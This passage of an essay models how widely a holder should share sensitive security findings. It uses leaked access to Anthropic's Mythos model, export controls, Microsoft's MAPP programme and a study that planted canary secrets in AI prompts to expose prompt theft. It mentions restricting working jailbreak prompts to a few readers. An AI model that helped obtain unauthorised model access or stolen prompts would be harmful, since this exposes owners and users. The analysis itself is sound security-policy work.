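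A small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Two weeks later the group reportedly still had access. It showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and a source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

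David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies. The probability model supports his view: if each of 2,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. But the known break-in came through a contractor, who wouldn't appear in a count of partner companies, so the count has to include everyone who can access the AI model, including suppliers' staff.

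Lindner also assumed that China already had Mythos, which was a guess. In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the export controls. Nobody has confirmed that the group had access.

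The Mythos circle was still useful. Mozilla used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. This work didn't duplicate Microsoft's work on Windows. The simple model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that all reviewers look for the same error, which ten of them usually find. When each recipient has something of its own to repair, a much larger circle can be worth the risk.

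A holder who shares a secret with a large circle should plan for a leak, though. In the model, adding a 101st person raises the chance of a leak by less than 0.4 percentage points, because the secret has probably leaked already. At that size, keeping out the remaining defenders gives little protection, and the holder may do better to warn them all.

### Controls that lower the chance of a leak

A holder can also make each recipient less likely to leak. Most ways of doing this make the recipient's checking worse.

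| Control | How it limits leaks | What it costs scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The owner can see who opened the finding and when | Reviewers may hold back if the company can see what interests them |
| Secure rooms | Nobody takes a copy home | Reviewers can't use their own tools, and some can't travel |
| Staged detail | Only a few people hold the most dangerous part | Most reviewers can't repeat the test |
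| Traceable copies | A leaked copy shows whose it was | Reviewers can't stay anonymous |
| Expiry dates | Old copies disappear | Nobody can recheck the finding when they learn something new |

The White House's unpublished framework reportedly uses two of these, logs and a high-security environment. Secure rooms provide scrutiny only if people visit them. Microsoft once tried them in China, where officials could inspect its source code for hidden backdoors. It has since closed the rooms and said that nobody had visited one since 2019.

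Giving the full details to only some readers is the easiest control to justify. For example, ten people might read a description of a jailbreak while only three get the working prompts. If each person with the prompts independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, this lowers the chance of a leak from about 10% to 3%, and the other seven readers can still dispute the method. The Traffic Light Protocol's labels allow this kind of split.

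Traceable copies helped Microsoft in 2012, when its markers in the leaked code pointed to MAPP. They don't stop a leak, and someone who rewrites a technique in their own words removes the mark, but they can reveal leaks that nobody intended. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing its own web links and fake login details. Strangers opened the links and used the logins, according to BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' prompts to companies that run AI models, dropped three of those companies after researchers discovered prompt theft (The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026)).

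Even a trustworthy reviewer could unknowingly leak a secret finding by pasting it into an AI service for help. The holder could ban outside AI tools, but many reviewers would then work more slowly and catch less.

Expiry dates are least burdensome when the review is short and the finding concerns one version of a product. The holder can also remove people who aren't using what they receive. MAPP members must report on the information after 10 days and on the protections they built after 30 days, and Microsoft can suspend members that don't meet these requirements.

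The model gives a rough idea of when controls are worth using. Suppose again that a leak is ten times as harmful as a missed error, and that controls cut each person's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.2%. If each reviewer still catches 30% of errors, the best group size grows from four to eight, and the expected harm falls from 63 to 22. If the controls halve what each reviewer catches, to 15%, the expected harm is 38 with 13 reviewers. If they cut it to 5%, the expected harm is 75 even with the best number of reviewers, 19, which is worse than having no controls.

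### Signs that the circle is the wrong size

Errors that surface only after release are the clearest sign that a circle is too narrow. Hackers got around Microsoft's first SharePoint repairs, and the company had to issue further fixes less than two weeks later. After Google published a proof about its secret quantum algorithm, an outside team found a hole in the proof. One late discovery proves little, since in the model even ten good reviewers miss 3% of errors. A holder should worry if outsiders regularly catch more errors in the first month than the reviewers did beforehand.

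People may also start to bypass the channel. In *A shared responsibility* (May 2026), Microsoft complained that researchers had made several flaws public without telling the company first, which put customers at unnecessary risk. The researchers might have found the official route too slow or unrewarding, or just wanted attention. A company that sees this happen repeatedly should ask them why.

Another sign is that people with an obvious use for the information don't have it. After the US export order in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs (Constantin 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Security leaders asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that they put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export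 controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

A circle is probably too wide if outsiders act on the information before its release, as the SharePoint hackers may have done on 7 July. Earlier signs are that the holder can't produce a current list of who has access, that some recipients have never opened the file, or that a member has a legal duty to report to somebody else.

An access list can include people who don't need access and leave out people who do. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group got Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic could have fixed that without lengthening the list by removing a contractor's staff who didn't need the model and giving their places to the agency.
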